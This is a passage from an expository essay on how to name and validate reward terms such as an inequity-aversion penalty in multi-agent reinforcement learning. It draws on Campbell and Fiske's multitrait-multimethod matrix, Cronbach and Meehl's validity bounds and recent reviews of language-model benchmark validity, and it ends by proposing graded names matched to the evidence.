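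A paper can avoid most of the loss by introducing "a payoff-difference penalty, adapted from Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion" and then calling it a "payoff-difference penalty." Readers can still find the related economics research, and "inequity aversion" still refers to a human trait in a model of people.

That settles what to call the formula, but researchers also need a word for what the agent does after training, and even a neutral word can imply too much. "Payoff-equalising agent", for example, would have been false of the agents that stopped moving in Demir and colleagues' Harvest game.

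## How should the evidence be scored, and how strong a name does it support?

When a researcher tests an agent in several games, some of the scores may agree for reasons unrelated to inequity aversion. For example, scores from two button games may agree only because both count button presses. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) presents a way to arrange scores that makes this kind of agreement easy to spot.

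### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A score depends on both, and a single test can't separate their effects. They ask researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put the correlations between all the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

One of their examples is a 1937 study of drives in rats. In an activity wheel, the scores for hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as repeated tests of the same drive. But hunger in the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger in an obstruction box. The wheel scores probably depended largely on how rats behave in wheels.

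They give four criteria for reading the matrix:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither a trait nor a method.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same way whichever methods the researcher uses.

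The first criterion concerns convergent evidence, and the other three concern discriminant evidence. Few of the measures that Campbell and Fiske examined met all four. In data they considered typical of the best personality ratings of the time, trainee psychologists' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .46 with their teammates' ratings of them. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand a correlation of .90 from agents.

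### An invented population of agents

Suppose a researcher trains 200 agents, each with its own randomly chosen alpha, beta and altruism weight. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

The altruism weight needs some care. If an agent also puts a weight $w$ on its partner's payoff, Fehr and Schmidt's formula becomes

$$(1+w)\,x_i - (\alpha - w)\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - (\beta + w)\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

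Dividing the reward by $1+w$ changes no choices, so the agent behaves as if it had an alpha of $(\alpha-w)/(1+w)$, a beta of $(\beta+w)/(1+w)$ and no altruism. For example, an agent with an alpha of 1, a beta of 0.3 and an altruism weight of 0.4 makes the same choices as one with an alpha of 0.43, a beta of 0.5 and no altruism. The researcher could not recover all three weights from any game between the two players, and therefore applies the altruism weight to a third agent, a bystander whose earnings the inequity term ignores.

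After training, the researcher switches learning off and scores each agent on each trait in three games.

| Trait | Button games | Ultimatum game | Resource game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Pays to remove a richer partner's apples | Refuses low shares | Pays for small fines on richer agents |
| Beta | Pays to give apples to a poorer partner | Shares with a partner known to accept anything | Cleans more when it is ahead |
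| Altruism | Pays to feed the bystander | Accepts offers that cost it apples but feed the bystander | Cleans a stream that waters only the bystander's field |

Nine scores give 36 correlations. The next table shows the eight that involve the alpha score from the button games, for two possible outcomes of the experiment.

| Correlation of the button-game alpha score with | Outcome that supports the name | Outcome driven by the shared game |
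|---|---|---|
| Alpha, ultimatum game | .62 | .14 |
| Alpha, resource game | .51 | .09 |
| Beta, button games | .18 | .66 |
| Altruism, button games | .15 | .61 |
| Beta, ultimatum game | .05 | .12 |
| Altruism, ultimatum game | .03 | .08 |
| Beta, resource game | −.04 | .10 |
| Altruism, resource game | .06 | .11 |

In the outcome that supports the name, the two highest correlations are with alpha in the other games. Agents that pay to remove a richer partner's apples also tend to refuse low shares and to fine richer agents, although these actions look different. The correlations of .18 and .15 suggest that some agents press buttons slightly more readily than others. If the three traits are also nearly unrelated in each of the other games, all four criteria hold.

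When the shared game drives the outcome, the alpha score correlates with the other button scores and with little else. The agents probably differ mainly in how readily they press buttons. A researcher who ran only the button games would have found three scores that correlate above .60 and might have reported a general concern for fairness.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

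Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, seems to be misnamed. One question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues don't treat every weak correlation as a fault, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other.

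### What is different about agents

Psychologists mostly have to take people's differences as they find them, but the designer of a population of agents chooses how much the agents differ, and this choice affects the correlations. Suppose two scores each equal an agent's alpha plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. If $V$ is the variance of alpha across the agents, the scores correlate

$$r = \frac{V}{V + 0.5}.$$

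With alphas spread evenly from 0 to 5, $V$ is about 2.08 and the correlation is .81. With alphas from 0.5 to 1.5, $V$ is about 0.08 and the correlation falls to .14, even though the games and the noise are the same. Campbell and Fiske warned that a narrow sample depresses correlations. With agents, researchers are probably more tempted to make the sample too wide, since adding a few extreme agents is easy and makes any test look better.

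It helps to report how much behaviour changes with alpha and compare the change with the prediction. In the ultimatum game, raising alpha from 0 to 1 should raise the refusal threshold from 0 to 0.33, while raising it from 1 to 5 should add only 0.12. These predictions don't depend on how many agents the researcher trained at each value.

The designer can also create correlations between traits. If the designer always raises alpha and beta together to strengthen the whole term, the two scores will rise together whether or not the agents treat being ahead and being behind separately. The weights should vary independently, as they roughly did among the people Blanco and colleagues tested.

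Differences in ability cause a similar problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that general capabilities extracted from language models' scores are often little more than a proxy for model size when the analysis doesn't account for it. Agents that trained for longer may likewise do better at every game that requires finding a button, so training length and network size should stay fixed.

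Agents trained with the same reward weights differ only by random seed, the number that sets their starting point and the chance events in training. Suppose 50 agents with an alpha of 1 all refuse offers below one third, and all fine a richer partner until the payoffs are equal. Every agent behaves as the theory predicts, but refusals and fines can't be correlated because neither varies across the agents. When they do vary, a correlation across seeds shows whether agents that happen to refuse more also fine more. That matters for calling one agent more inequity-averse than another, but much less for establishing what the reward term does.

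As with the capuchins, repeated tests of one individual don't add to the sample. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour 30 times each, and treated the sample size as 25. Even a correlation of .40 between the models' answers and human ratings of their behaviour had a 95% interval from −.18 to .70. Agents that learned in the same group aren't fully independent, because they adapted to each other, so the safest sample size is the number of groups.

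The study by Contreras also shows that consistency is weak evidence of validity. The questionnaire's five scales all had reliabilities of at least .93, but on average they correlated only .09 with the human ratings. Similarly, an agent could give the same answer to every version of a bargaining game, yet behave in an apple field in a way unrelated to that answer.

### How much of the score is the trait?

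Cronbach and Meehl wrote that the task is "to state as definitely as possible the degree of validity", and they thought it was a mistake to ask simply whether a test is valid. They showed how two correlations can put rough bounds on that degree.

Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 16% (.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound is 36% (.60²).

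An agent's refusals could replace the creativity test, and the same bounds would apply if refusals correlated .40 with how slowly the agent presses buttons when alone and .60 with how much it pays to fine richer agents. The lower bound is the weaker of the two because, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the test and the laboratory problem may overlap in something irrelevant. For example, slow agents might both miss the "accept" button and collide with richer neighbours while the fining beam is on. The percentages also describe only this population of agents, since a wider spread of alphas would raise the lower bound.

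A range of 36% to 84% is wide, but it is more useful than a verdict of "valid". The researcher can see from it that the refusals reflect something besides inequity aversion, and that further controls for slowness might narrow the range.

### Which link failed?

Suppose an agent trained with an alpha of 1 accepts 25 apples out of 100, when the theory predicts it will refuse anything below a third. The prediction assumes that training made the agent averse to being behind, that the agent sees both shares and knows a refusal leaves both players with nothing, that alpha has its original scale, and that inequity-averse players really do refuse such offers. Cronbach and Meehl write that after a failed prediction "any link in the chain may be wrong". Freiesleben identifies this as a version of the Duhem–Quine problem in philosophy, that an experiment never tests one hypothesis in isolation.

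When two measures of the same trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The last would mean that refusing low shares and fining richer players are separate habits with the same name. Blanco and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility for people too.

The result alone doesn't settle which explanation is right, but further tests can check the links separately. The researcher can run agents with known motives through the same game. An agent trained on a spite weight of −0.3 should refuse 20 apples and accept 25. If it does, the game probably works, and the problem is more likely to be in the inequity-trained agent. If the spiteful agent accepts 20 as well, the problem is more likely to be in the game. The researcher can also check that the agent prefers (5, 5) to (3, 3) when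 it uses the same two buttons. Any agent that understands the buttons should have this preference unless it is extremely spiteful.

If the same prediction fails for people, as it did for the Royal Holloway participants' first moves in the prisoner's dilemma, the most likely explanation is that the theory is wrong.

### What researchers do now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, though 47.8% of the definitions concerned a contested concept. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

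The figure of 53.4% is generous, because it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two people coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged .524, where 1 is perfect. Papers on reward terms may do better or worse, and the tests needed for an agent's name are more demanding than most of those the reviewers looked for.

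Bean and colleagues recommend that authors define the concept, say which parts of it they leave out, control for irrelevant skills, analyse errors and explain why the task fits the definition. These recommendations all apply easily to reward terms.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish five forms of validity: whether a test covers the relevant cases, whether it predicts a known standard, whether it measures the intended construct, whether the results hold in other settings, and what follows from using the test. Like Kane, they want stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond what the researcher measured.

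Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on biology, physics and chemistry. A high score could support the claim that a model answers such questions accurately, that it answers graduate-level questions in specialised fields, or that it has general reasoning abilities beyond current human expertise. The test directly measures what the narrowest claim describes, so the main concerns are whether the questions cover the subjects and whether the result holds elsewhere. The broadest claim also requires a theory of reasoning and evidence that the test measures it. Salaudeen and colleagues consider an explicit nomological network vital for such claims, and say that AI research still lacks one.

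### A proposal for grading names

The same approach suggests the four grades of name below for a reward term and the agents trained on it. These grades are a proposal, and the exact boundaries between them are a matter of judgement.

| What the name describes | Example wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | "Trained with a payoff-difference penalty" | The exact formula, weights and decay |
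| Behaviour in one game | "Agents with the penalty fined richer agents more often in Harvest" | Several separately trained groups, a comparison with selfish agents and with a placebo term, and uncertainty estimates |
| A disposition across games | "Averse to unequal payoffs in two-player games where it sees both payoffs" | Tests with learning off in at least two unlike games, on both sides of equality; more agreement within traits than within games; behaviour that changes when the researcher edits the others' earnings |
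| The human trait | "Inequity-averse" | All of the above, plus sensitivity to who did the work, similar choices with new partners, and confirmation by other researchers in games of their own |

The requirement of two dissimilar games comes from Campbell and Fiske, who considered agreement between two clearly different methods the minimum for convergence. They also pointed out that researchers can distinguish a trait only from the other traits they test. A paper that claims a disposition should therefore list the alternatives it ruled out, such as altruism, spite and selfishness.

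An agent must be sensitive to work to earn the human name, because people's sense of inequity clearly depends on work. Many agents trained on the formula will therefore probably reach only the third grade, where "inequality-averse" would be a fair short name. Sensitivity to intentions is worth testing too, but the human evidence on it is too mixed to make it a condition.

A sensible approach is to require each kind of evidence in the table and to decide before testing how many failures within each kind are acceptable. If the score were simply the number of tests passed, ten easy passes in apple games could outweigh the discovery that the agent ignores everyone else's earnings, which should rule out any name that implies comparison. Requiring the agent to pass every test would be too strict, because an agent that truly has the disposition and has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent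 tests would pass all 20 only about 36% of the time.

Researchers should score aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind separately. An agent that avoids being ahead in several games but accepts every low offer should be called "averse to being ahead" rather than "inequity-averse".
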